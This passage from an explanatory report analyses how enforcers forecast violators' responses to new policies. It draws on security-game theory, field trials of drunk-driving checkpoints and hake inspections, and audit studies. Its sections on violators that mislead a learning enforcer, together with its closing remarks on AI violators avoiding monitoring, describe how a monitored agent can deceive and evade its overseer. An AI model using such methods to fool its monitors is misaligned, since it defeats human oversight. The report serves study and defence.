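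This remedy has a drawback for anyone who wants to keep prediction and choice separate, because it selects predictors by how well the enforcer does with their answers. Bengio and colleagues want to forbid this kind of selection in training their Scientist AI. The enforcer's goals shape the resulting predictor's answers, so they are no longer honest estimates of where the elephants are. An alternative is to keep the estimates honest and make the patrol plan more cautious, as the inspector does with her margin. None of the four methods did this, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain a margin would have achieved.

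### Forecasts for policies nobody has tried

An enforcer's records come from its past policies, but the forecasts it needs most are often for policies it has never used. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized governments' use of economic models for this reason. Economists estimated the models from behavior that people had chosen in response to past policies. When a policy changes, people's best choices change too, and the old estimates stop applying. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a historical relation between inflation and unemployment, which some economists mistook for a fixed trade-off that a government could exploit.

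If the inspector has never set c above 0.5, her records show the violator at A every time. They fit any switching point above 0.5 equally well. More records from the same policies wouldn't narrow the range, so she needs some theory of the violator's payoffs or a way to extrapolate.

*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey by De Nittis and Trovò (2018), describes a model called SHARP. When attackers haven't yet faced a particular combination of features, such as patrol coverage, animal density and distance, SHARP averages their results on the most similar combinations they have faced. In the two-site example, a forecaster that copied the nearest recorded policy would place the switch halfway between the highest c recorded with A and the lowest recorded with B. With records at 0.5 and 0.8, that is 0.65, and the inspector loses 1.95. With records at 0.4 and 0.7,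 it is 0.55, and she loses 4.5. The forecaster is equally good in both cases, and the losses differ because her agency happened to try different policies.

A model can also fit its records and still be wrong about the effect of a policy change. De Nittis and Trovò report that an earlier model, fitted to experiments with human subjects, implied that people were attracted to heavily patrolled areas. The subjects had mostly chosen targets with moderate to very low coverage. An agency that trusted this model might have expected more patrols to attract more poachers. SHARP corrected the error by changing how the model weighs probabilities.

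Extrapolation works better when violators make mistakes. Many of the models in the survey assume that attackers are more likely to choose better targets but sometimes choose worse ones. Suppose the violator in the two-site example chooses each site with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its gain there. The logarithm of the ratio of violations at A to violations at B is then 6 − 10c. At c = 0.3 the inspector would see 95 percent of violations at A, and at c = 0.5 she would see 73 percent. A straight line through the two logarithms reaches zero at c = 0.6, so she can find the switching point without trying policies near it. She couldn't do this with a violator that never errs, because it would commit every violation at A until it switched. For many sites, the survey describes a method that learns this kind of error-prone attacker's behavior from responses to only three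 policies, as long as the attacker chooses every site often enough for the defender to measure that site's share of attacks.

Economists have also replied that Lucas's critique need not rule out every forecast from past data. Leeper and Zha's *Modest Policy Interventions* (2002) defines a modest intervention as one that doesn't significantly change people's beliefs about which policy regime is in place, and so doesn't change their behavior much. Old estimates can remain useful for such interventions. In an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Leeper criticized both economists who concluded that policy analysis was impossible and those who thought better-founded models had solved the problem. He preferred to ask which parts of a model to keep trusting after an unexpected policy change.

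The two-site example shows why an enforcer can't use a change's size to judge whether it is modest. Raising c from 0 to 0.5 leaves the violator at A, while lowering it from 0.61 to 0.59 raises the inspector's loss from 1.83 to 4.1 once the violator learns of the change. This is consistent with Leeper and Zha's definition of modesty, which depends on a change's effect on beliefs and behavior. But to apply that definition, the inspector needs to know roughly where the violator switches sites, which is what she wanted to learn from the forecast. A supervisor therefore can't ensure that an AI enforcer's forecasts stay reliable just by limiting it to small changes.

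The reply is stronger when there are many violators. If their switching points are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.7, a change of 0.02 within that range makes only a tenth of them switch, and last year's records remain a fair guide. The reply also holds for a while against a single violator that is slow to notice a change. If the inspector quietly moves from 0.61 to 0.5, the violator keeps going to B and the inspector loses 1.5 a day until the violator finds out.

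### The optimizer's curse

An enforcer that picks the policy with the best forecast tends to pick one whose forecast is too optimistic. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It arises even if the forecasts are unbiased, because overestimating how well a policy will do makes the enforcer more likely to pick it.

Suppose ten policies would each lose the enforcer 2.5, and the forecasts of those losses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the ten forecasts will be about 1.7 on average, so if she picks that policy, she expects to lose about 1.7 but loses 2.5. The gap grows as she compares more policies, since the lowest forecast averages about 1.2 with 100 policies and about 0.6 with 10,000.

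In that example she misjudges how much she will lose, but her choice does no harm because all the policies are equally good. The curse can lead her to a worse policy when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose she also has a familiar policy that loses 2.2 and whose forecast is exact. If the other 100 are untried, at least one will almost certainly have a forecast below 2.2, so she will abandon the familiar policy for one that loses 2.5.

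The damage is much greater in the two-site example, because the mistakes with the largest true losses have the smallest forecast losses. If a forecaster wrongly predicts B at c = 0.5, the forecast loss is 1.5. The same mistake at c = 0.1 gives a forecast loss of 0.3, while the true loss is 9. Suppose the inspector compares the 11 policies c = 0, 0.1, ..., 1. At each value up to 0.6, the violator would go to A, but the forecaster has a 5 percent chance of wrongly predicting B. Its other forecasts are right.

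| Policies compared | Loss with perfect forecasts | Chance of at least one false B | Expected loss with the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.1 | 30% | 3.6 |
| 101 | 1.83 | 96% | 8.1 |

Comparing more policies helps the inspector a little when her forecasts are perfect, but when they are occasionally wrong, it leads her almost every time to one of the worst policies available. This gives the enforcer a reason to use a milder choice rule even if its score omits nothing. If one of the four best-looking policies rested on a false forecast, an inspector who chose among the four at random would pick it only a quarter of the time.

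The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and a sensible inspector would catch many of them. She knows that more coverage of A makes A less attractive, so if the violator goes to B when coverage of A is 0.1, it must also go there at 0.2. A single forecast of B among several forecasts of A must therefore be a mistake. This check removes scattered errors, but it can't correct a forecaster that predicts the switch from A to B at the wrong level of coverage.

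Another remedy is to discount surprising forecasts. If the true losses of untried policies average 2.5 and vary about as much as the forecasting errors do, the best estimate is halfway between 2.5 and the forecast. A forecast of 1.5 then becomes an estimate of 2. The enforcer should discount more heavily where she knows less, which favors familiar policies.

She can also test the leading candidates on fresh data. Handina and colleagues did this when they chose among saved versions of a predictor. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, choosing the best of K versions on

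2 ln(2K/δ)/ε²

new cases gives a result within ε of the best version with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten versions, with ε and δ both 0.05, this takes about 4,800 cases. For 10,000 versions it takes about 10,300, so a thousand times as many candidates needs only about twice the testing. Handina and colleagues could reuse the same cases for every version because they could compute how their simulated attackers would respond. A real agency can observe the response to an untried policy only by adopting it.

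### Violators that mislead the forecaster

A violator that knows the enforcer is learning from its behavior can also cause forecast errors on purpose. Gan and colleagues give an example with two targets, A and B, and one guard. The defender loses 1 from any successful attack, while the attacker gains 3 from a success at A, 1 from a success at B and nothing if it is caught. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time, and the attacker earns 0.75 on average. If the attacker always behaves as if A were worth only 1, the defender learns to split her time evenly. The attacker then earns 1.5 on average, and the defender's expected loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. As long as the attacker keeps behaving this way, she can't distinguish it from one that really has those payoffs.

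They prove that an attacker free to imitate any payoffs can always do best by leading the defender to her worst-case policy. If that policy gives every site some coverage but none full coverage, every optimal lie leads her to it, and one such lie is to pretend that the game is zero-sum. The defender then learns nothing useful from observing the attacker, because she could have worked out her worst-case policy without doing so.

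In the two-site example, the violator wants the inspector to spend more time at A so that it can go to B more safely. Suppose the inspector tries each value of c in her binary search for a day, and the violator acts as if it switched at 0.76. It has to go to A on three days when B would have given it a higher payoff, and loses about 4.7 in total. The inspector then settles at about 0.76 and loses 2.28 a day instead of 1.8. The violator gets about 1.04 a day at B instead of 0.4, so it makes up its loss in about eight days. It no longer needs to pretend, because B really is its best choice at 0.76.

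The violator couldn't profit by claiming a much higher switch. If it appeared to go to A for every c up to 0.9, the inspector would choose 0.9, expecting to catch it there nine times out of ten. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that, in general, a follower can mislead the leader into any outcome that gives her at least her worst-case payoff, and into no others. The follower acts as if it would answer any other commitment with a response that hurts her. A crude version of this could be detected, because the responses might not fit any possible set of payoffs. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always find false payoffs that do fit, and can compute them efficiently.

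Deception can therefore take away everything the enforcer hoped to gain from learning, but once she has settled on a policy, it can't leave her worse off than the worst-case policy would. She still bears the losses from the learning period, which both papers leave out. The results also assume that she learns only from the violator's behavior. If she estimates its payoffs from black-market prices or fuel costs, it can't mislead her just by choosing the wrong site.

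### Making deception unprofitable

The deception works because the inspector always adopts the policy that looks best against the payoffs she has learned. Gan and colleagues propose that she instead commit in advance to a rule that specifies a policy for each type of violator she might appear to face. The violator knows the rule and chooses which type to imitate, so this is also a Stackelberg game, but the inspector commits to a rule for choosing policies rather than to a single policy.

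Suppose the inspector knows that the violator is either the ordinary one, which switches at 0.6, or a zero-sum one, which switches at 10/13. If it behaves like the ordinary one, she sets c just above 0.6 as before. If it behaves like the zero-sum one, she sets c just below 10/13, where a zero-sum violator goes to A. She loses 2.31 against a real zero-sum violator, as she would have otherwise. But an ordinary violator that kept imitating the zero-sum one would have to go to A, where it loses 0.6 a day on average, so it does better by behaving honestly.

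The inspector loses more from this remedy when she must allow for more types of violator. Suppose some violators switch at 0.7. The ordinary violator could imitate them and earn 0.8 a day at B. To remove this temptation, the inspector can set c just below 0.7 in 40 percent of such cases and just above it in the rest. Her average loss against a violator that really switches at 0.7 then rises from 2.1 to 2.46, which is more than she would lose under the worst-case policy.

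Gan and colleagues judge a rule by the share of the truthful payoff that the defender keeps against the attacker type for which the rule does worst. For a finite list of types, they give an efficient algorithm that finds the best rule, and under that rule no attacker gains by lying. For unknown types, they suggest that the defender use the policy that would be best if the behavior were honest, with tiny random adjustments that determine which of several equally attractive sites the attacker should prefer. An honest attacker doesn't mind the adjustments because the sites are worth the same to it, but an impostor does, because the sites are equal only under the payoffs it is pretending to have.

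In tests of these rules on randomly generated games, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception when the possible attacker types were themselves random. She lost a great deal when the list always included a zero-sum type, though the best rule sometimes recovered almost all of that loss. The danger therefore depends on whether the defender would find a zero-sum attacker believable, as many security agencies probably would.

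Haghtalab and colleagues offer a different remedy, which is for the inspector to wait before using what the violator's behavior reveals. This works only if the violator values the present more than the future, perhaps because it may soon be out of business. Suppose a violator loses 1.5 today by responding falsely, gains an extra 0.64 a day once the inspector acts on the false response, and values a gain at 10 percent less for each day it is delayed. If she acts the next day, the future gains are worth 5.8 to the violator today. If she waits 14 days, they are worth less than the 1.5 it loses, so it has no reason to lie.

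If the violator values each round at γ times the one before and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything after a delay of D rounds is worth at most γ<sup>D</sup>/(1 − γ) to it, so it will never give up more than that now to mislead the enforcer. A delay of 70 rounds is enough to limit the sacrifice to 0.01 when γ is 0.9, but 922 rounds are called for when γ is 0.99. The delay needed against a patient smuggling organization could therefore be impractically long. The enforcer can lose less time by adopting policies in batches and studying all the responses to a batch together, so that she keeps learning while she waits. If she doesn't know γ, she can run several copies of the method with different delays, though this gives a weaker guarantee.

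### Planning for near-best responses

Even with delay, the violator may mislead the enforcer by choosing a site that is slightly worse for itself, so the enforcer needs methods that tolerate near-best responses. Suppose the violator in the two-site example will give up as much as 0.5 to mislead the inspector. The difference between its gains at the two sites is 10c − 6, so its choices are unreliable only for c between 0.55 and 0.65. With CLINCH, the search method of Haghtalab and colleagues, the inspector allows for this by drawing a weaker conclusion from each choice. If the violator goes to A at c = 0.5, she concludes only that the switch is above 0.45. She can then choose a value just above 0.65, where the violator would lose more by going to A than it is willing to give up.

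De Nittis and Trovò describe an older method, MATCH, that builds this caution into the choice of policy. It limits how much the defender can suffer when the attacker departs from its best response. Her extra loss may be no more than β times what the attacker gives up. In the two-site example, a violator that goes to A when B is better gives up 10c − 6 and costs the inspector an extra 10 − 13c. The condition is therefore

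10 − 13c ≤ β(10c − 6),

and she chooses the smallest c that satisfies it.

| β | c | Loss if the violator goes to B | Loss if it goes to A instead | What going to A costs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.769 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 2.09 | 3.04 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.651 | 1.95 | 3.49 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.619 | 1.86 | 3.81 | 0.19 |
| no limit | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4 | 0 |

At β = 0 the inspector uses the worst-case policy and ignores her forecasts. As β grows, her policy approaches the Stackelberg policy, which relies completely on the forecasts. The margin of 0.05 that she chose at the start corresponds to a β of about 3.

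MATCH protects her against a violator that makes mistakes or accepts small sacrifices, but it calculates those sacrifices from the payoffs she believes the violator has. If an undetected violation at A is really worth 6 to the violator, it doesn't switch until c reaches 0.667. With β = 3 she would lose 3.49 every day, and the violator would be sacrificing nothing. She can allow for this by planning for a range of possible payoffs. Gan and colleagues point out that methods that use such a range without trying to learn more can't be manipulated but produce weaker policies. If she thinks a violation at A could be worth anything up to 6, she has to set c just above 0.667 and lose 2 a day.

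## How have real violators responded to changes in enforcement?

In the two most informative field experiments, violators adapted within weeks. Enforcers who varied where or when they appeared did better than those who kept to a fixed place or schedule, but some violators responded in ways a simple forecast would not have predicted. Randomized trials are the most direct test of conditional forecasts because they apply different policies to similar places at the same time, which lets researchers compare what violators do under each.

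### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in India

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan tried two ways of placing drunk-driving checkpoints in 2010 and 2011. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from 223 police stations. Each station's chief first ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly chose 75 stations to hold every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, 72 to rotate among all three places on random days, and 76 to hold no campaign. The campaigns lasted one to three months, with one to three checkpoints planned each week.

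The chiefs could judge where drunk drivers went only from a period when the police almost never checked. The fixed checkpoint policy relies on the single forecast that these drivers will keep going to the same places.

Rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by 35 percent over the campaign and the following 90 days. Night deaths fell by 36 percent, though the evidence for this is weaker. At stations with fixed checkpoints, night accidents fell by about 8 percent, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two policies is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. The paper's abstract gives reductions of 17 and 25 percent for rotation, but according to the main text those are averages over both policies. The counts cover each station's whole area, so they include accidents on roads the police never checked.

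Drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. Across all checkpoints, the police caught an average of about 1.3 drunk drivers a night. That number fell by about 0.1 with each week of the campaign at fixed checkpoints but hardly changed at rotating ones.

However, drivers didn't simply move to the next-best road. After the campaign, 109 stations held one more checkpoint, always at the second-ranked place. Stations that had rotated their checkpoints caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers there than stations that had held no campaign. Stations that had checked only the first-ranked road caught 32 percent fewer, whereas a simple forecast would predict more. That average difference could be due to chance, and the effect at these stations seems to have worn off after about 39 days.

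Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which a driver who meets a checkpoint on the first road infers that a crackdown is under way and expects checks on the second road too. In the fitted model, drivers stayed off the second road but soon returned to the third, where they had expected few checks to begin with.

How drivers respond to a policy depends on what they already believe about the police. The researchers used the model to find the best way to allocate 20 checkpoints under different beliefs.

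| Drivers' initial beliefs about the police | Police announce the start? | Best duration | Share of checkpoints on the first road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct | Yes | More than 22 days | 5% to 95% | 100% |

Drivers in Rajasthan expected any crackdown to end within days and thought checks on the third road unlikely, so the police needed a long campaign on every road to change their minds. When drivers already know that a campaign will last for weeks and that they could be checked on any road, the police only need to show that it has begun, which they can do fastest on the busiest road.

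The Stackelberg model assumes that violators know the policy, so it corresponds to the rows with correct beliefs. A police force that used it to plan a first campaign would have put nearly all its checkpoints on one road, much like the fixed policy that had no clear effect in the trial. These figures come from simulations, though, and some of the estimates behind them are imprecise. For example, the estimated loss to a driver from meeting a checkpoint has a standard error almost as large as the estimate. The researchers also had no later campaign to test the model on.

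### Predictable and unpredictable inspections in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) tested ways of enforcing the ban at street markets. Vendors travel in groups called circuits, which set up at different markets on different days. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections in September 2015. The national fisheries service was to visit 39 of these on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

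Inspectors can't record what vendors sell when no inspector is there, so the researchers sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake on about 900 visits. Compared with uninspected circuits, unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by about 19 percentage points. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two schedules is statistically significant (p = 0.036).

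A vendor who knows which market the inspectors visit can sell at another, like the violator in the two-site example. Vendors did sell more hake at markets where they had not met an inspector than at those where they had. This comparison is weaker evidence because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within each circuit.

Vendors also found ways to sell hake during inspections. Some hid it in coolers behind their price boards. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. The researchers had not anticipated this second trick, which worked because inspectors were lenient about frozen fish. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding or freezing it.

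A forecast that allowed only for selling or not selling would have missed these responses, and so would an agency that counted only the fish on display. In circuits with inspections but no other measures, fresh hake on display fell by about 18 points. Hake of any kind, including hidden and frozen fish, fell by 13 points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

More frequent inspections may even increase violations for a time. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, a vendor gains v from selling hake and pays a fine F if caught. Let p be the chance of inspection that the vendor expects, k the cost of hiding the fish, and g the chance that hiding it defeats an inspection. Selling openly is worth

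v − pF,

while selling hidden fish is worth

v − p(1 − g)F − k.

Each visit tends to raise p, but it also raises g, because vendors learn where inspectors don't look. Suppose v is 30, F is 200 and k is 5. A vendor who expects inspections a quarter of the time and doesn't know how to hide fish would lose 20 on average by selling, so doesn't sell. After more visits, the vendor expects inspections half the time but has learned to escape 80 percent of them. Selling hidden fish would now gain the vendor 5 on average, so the vendor starts selling again. The search methods described earlier assume that more coverage always makes a violation less profitable, which is false in this case.

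The trial gives only weak support for this prediction. Weekly visits reduced hake sales by about 16 percentage points, and twice-weekly visits reduced them by 7. The abstract presents frequent visits as less effective, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.28). In the researchers' simulations, frequent visits are more effective in the long run, once vendors have little left to learn.

The researchers also tested a campaign of letters, flyers and posters that asked consumers not to buy hake during the ban. The campaign reduced sales by about 13 points, nearly as much as inspections did on average, and vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide or freeze their fish.

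Some vendors responded to inspections in other markets. In uninspected markets within 10 kilometers of an inspected circuit, about 4 percent of vendors hid or froze hake, while none did so in markets further away. A forecast for one market may therefore need to condition on the policy in neighboring markets as well.

### Audits and inspections chosen by machine learning

Some tax and safety agencies have studied using machine learning to choose whom to inspect. The studies measure how much evasion the chosen audits find, or how people behave after an inspection. They provide little evidence on how violators would respond to the selection rule itself.

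Hertz, Sarzosa and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Specific Indirect Effects of Audits*, studied self-employed US taxpayers who claimed large deductions. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) placed a random tenth of them in a holdout group that it mostly didn't audit. It divided the rest equally between its old method of ranking candidates for audit, which added up certain expenses, and a new method that used a machine-learning estimate of noncompliance.

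Audits led people to report about $1,000 more in tax each year for the next four years. Among people who entered the experiment in 2018, the estimated increase was about $1,170 a year under the machine-learning ranking and $1,090 under the old one, a difference much smaller than the margin of error. The IRS can use these results to forecast what people will do after an audit, but the results don't show what taxpayers would do if they learned how the ranking worked. For example, they might move expenses into categories it ignores.

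*Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally made people more compliant afterwards, while audits by mail sometimes made them less so. A forecast based only on the number of audits, not their type, could therefore be wrong about whether compliance will rise or fall.

In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues) reports that the algorithm's choices were 18 percentage points less likely to be audited than the inspectors' choices, and that its audits detected 89 percent less evasion (47 percent in another version of the study). The lower audit rate reflects the behavior of the enforcer's staff, who may not carry out the policy the agency has adopted. Police in Rajasthan, similarly, held only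 about 63 percent of their assigned checkpoints. Violators respond to what staff actually do, so an agency has to forecast its staff's behavior as well.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a US workplace safety program that chose some of its inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries, or 9 percent, over the next five years. The paper estimates that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where machine learning predicted the largest benefit. This estimate relies on how firms responded under the existing program, but some employers might report fewer injuries if they learned that reports attracted inspectors.

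### Patrols at airports, in ports and in wildlife parks

The deployed security games that Sinha and colleagues survey include checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, US Coast Guard patrols in ports, and ranger patrols against poachers. For the airport and the Coast Guard, there is evidence only that schedules became less predictable. A random schedule is harder to predict, and an agency can confirm this by comparing its patrol records from before and after the change. But neither system has a control group like the stations without a campaign in Rajasthan, so there is no good estimate of how many violations would have occurred under the old schedules.

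Terrorist attacks are so rare that waiting longer won't show whether better patrols reduce them. An airport with a 1 percent chance of an attack each year has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. If better patrols halve the risk, that chance rises only to about 95 percent. Ten years without an attack are therefore almost as likely if the patrols do nothing as if they work well.

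Poaching happens often enough to measure, but the data usually come from rangers, who find more of it when they patrol more. Suppose poachers set 100 snares a month and rangers find 20 percent of them. If the rangers then double their patrols and find 40 percent, and the poachers respond by setting only 60 snares, the number found rises from 20 to 24 even though poaching has fallen by 40 percent.

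The snare count can also understate poaching. If poachers move to parts of the park that rangers rarely visit, rangers find fewer snares while poaching continues. Similarly, fixed checkpoints in Rajasthan caught fewer drivers from week to week without a clear fall in accidents.

A model of poaching can pass a field test without showing that patrols based on it will work. If rangers find more snares in the places the model rated as risky, the model has correctly forecast where poachers go under the present patrols. The test doesn't show where poachers will go once rangers concentrate on those places, or whether they will set fewer snares overall.

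The trials in India and Chile avoided this problem by using road accidents and mystery shoppers to measure violations, so the measure didn't depend on how often the police or inspectors came. The last checkpoint in Rajasthan was in the same kind of place at every station, whatever policy the station had followed. A wildlife park could do something similar by searching randomly chosen plots equally thoroughly, regardless of where rangers normally patrol.

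### Laboratory security games

In a laboratory, researchers can observe every attack, including those a real patrol would have missed. Participants see how much each target is worth and how likely it is to be guarded, then choose one to attack. Their choices are more scattered than they would be if everyone responded perfectly and had the same preferences, in which case they would all choose the same target unless there was a tie.

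The quantal response model, which the error-prone violator described earlier followed, allows for this. If U<sub>i</sub> is the expected gain from attacking target i, the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = e<sup>λU<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>λU<sub>j</sub></sup>.

λ measures how reliably people choose the better target. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows their choices approach the best response. The table shows the model's results for the two-site example, leaving out the option of staying at home.

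| λ | Chance of going to A at c = 0.61 | Inspector's loss at c = 0.61 | Best c | Loss at best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.87 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 48% | 2.81 | 0.74 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 38% | 2.61 | 0.66 | 2.05 |
| No limit | 0% | 1.83 | Just above 0.6 | 1.8 |

An inspector who sets c = 0.61 expects to lose 1.83, but if the violator makes mistakes, she may lose more than 2.31, the most she could lose under the worst-case policy. At λ = 1, her best policy improves on the worst-case policy by only about 0.01. At λ = 0, the violator ignores her policy, so the plan she first made from past records is correct.

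Subjective utility quantal response also changes how people value a target. An expected gain multiplies each payoff by its probability. The subjective version that De Nittis and Trovò describe instead adds up the coverage, the reward and the penalty, each with its own weight:

U<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>1</sub> × coverage<sub>i</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> × reward<sub>i</sub> + w<sub>3</sub> × penalty<sub>i</sub>.

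Researchers estimate the weights from people's choices. In the two-site example, the penalties are equal and the rewards are 4 and 2. If w<sub>1</sub> is −10 and w<sub>2</sub> is 1, the sites are equally attractive at c = 0.6, as before. A violator who dislikes coverage twice as much, with w<sub>1</sub> at −20, switches at 0.55, and one who dislikes it half as much switches at 0.7. The inspector would therefore need to estimate these weights before choosing c.

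Perfect best response is easy to beat as a prediction of individual choices because it gives every target except the best a probability of zero. A single participant who chooses another target refutes it. If researchers score models by the probability they gave to all the observed choices together, perfect best response then scores zero, while quantal response always scores above zero. Researchers can't express this improvement as a percentage because the score they are comparing against is zero.

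The evidence that these models reduced the defender's losses is less clear. De Nittis and Trovò call MATCH, the cautious method described earlier, the best algorithm up to 2013, although it doesn't model human behavior. If they are right, policies based on quantal response had not beaten MATCH by then.

*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) used recorded human choices to compare two ways of training a model of attackers. One fits the model to past attacks and then computes a patrol policy from it. The other trains the model directly to maximize the defender's payoff, like some of the methods Handina and colleagues tested. The data covered 44 games with eight targets and 44 with 24, with 30 to 45 attacks recorded in each game.

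Training for the defender's payoff usually gave better results, by as much as 33 percent in the eight-target games, though not when the researchers had fewer than ten of those games to learn from. In the 24-target games, with only two games to learn from, the policy from the ordinary method barely beat spreading the guards evenly. The researchers calculated these payoffs from choices people made under a different patrol policy, so showing that the new policies reduce losses would require new participants to play against them.

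Laboratory results may also not carry over to real violators. Participants are shown the exact coverage, while the drivers in Rajasthan had to learn it by encountering the police.

### AI violators

None of these trials, deployments or laboratory games provides comparable evidence about AI violators. The language model experiments described earlier measured how deeply the models reasoned in abstract games, not how they would respond to a change in inspections. The human results can't substitute for that evidence, because a value of λ fitted to laboratory participants, or the few weeks that fish vendors needed to learn the inspectors' habits, may not apply to an AI system.

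A comparable study would randomly assign copies of an AI system to different monitoring policies and tell some copies how likely an inspection was. It would count violations with a separate check that worked equally well under every policy. To be useful for conditional forecasting, the study would also have to record new ways of avoiding detection, as the mystery shoppers did in Chile.
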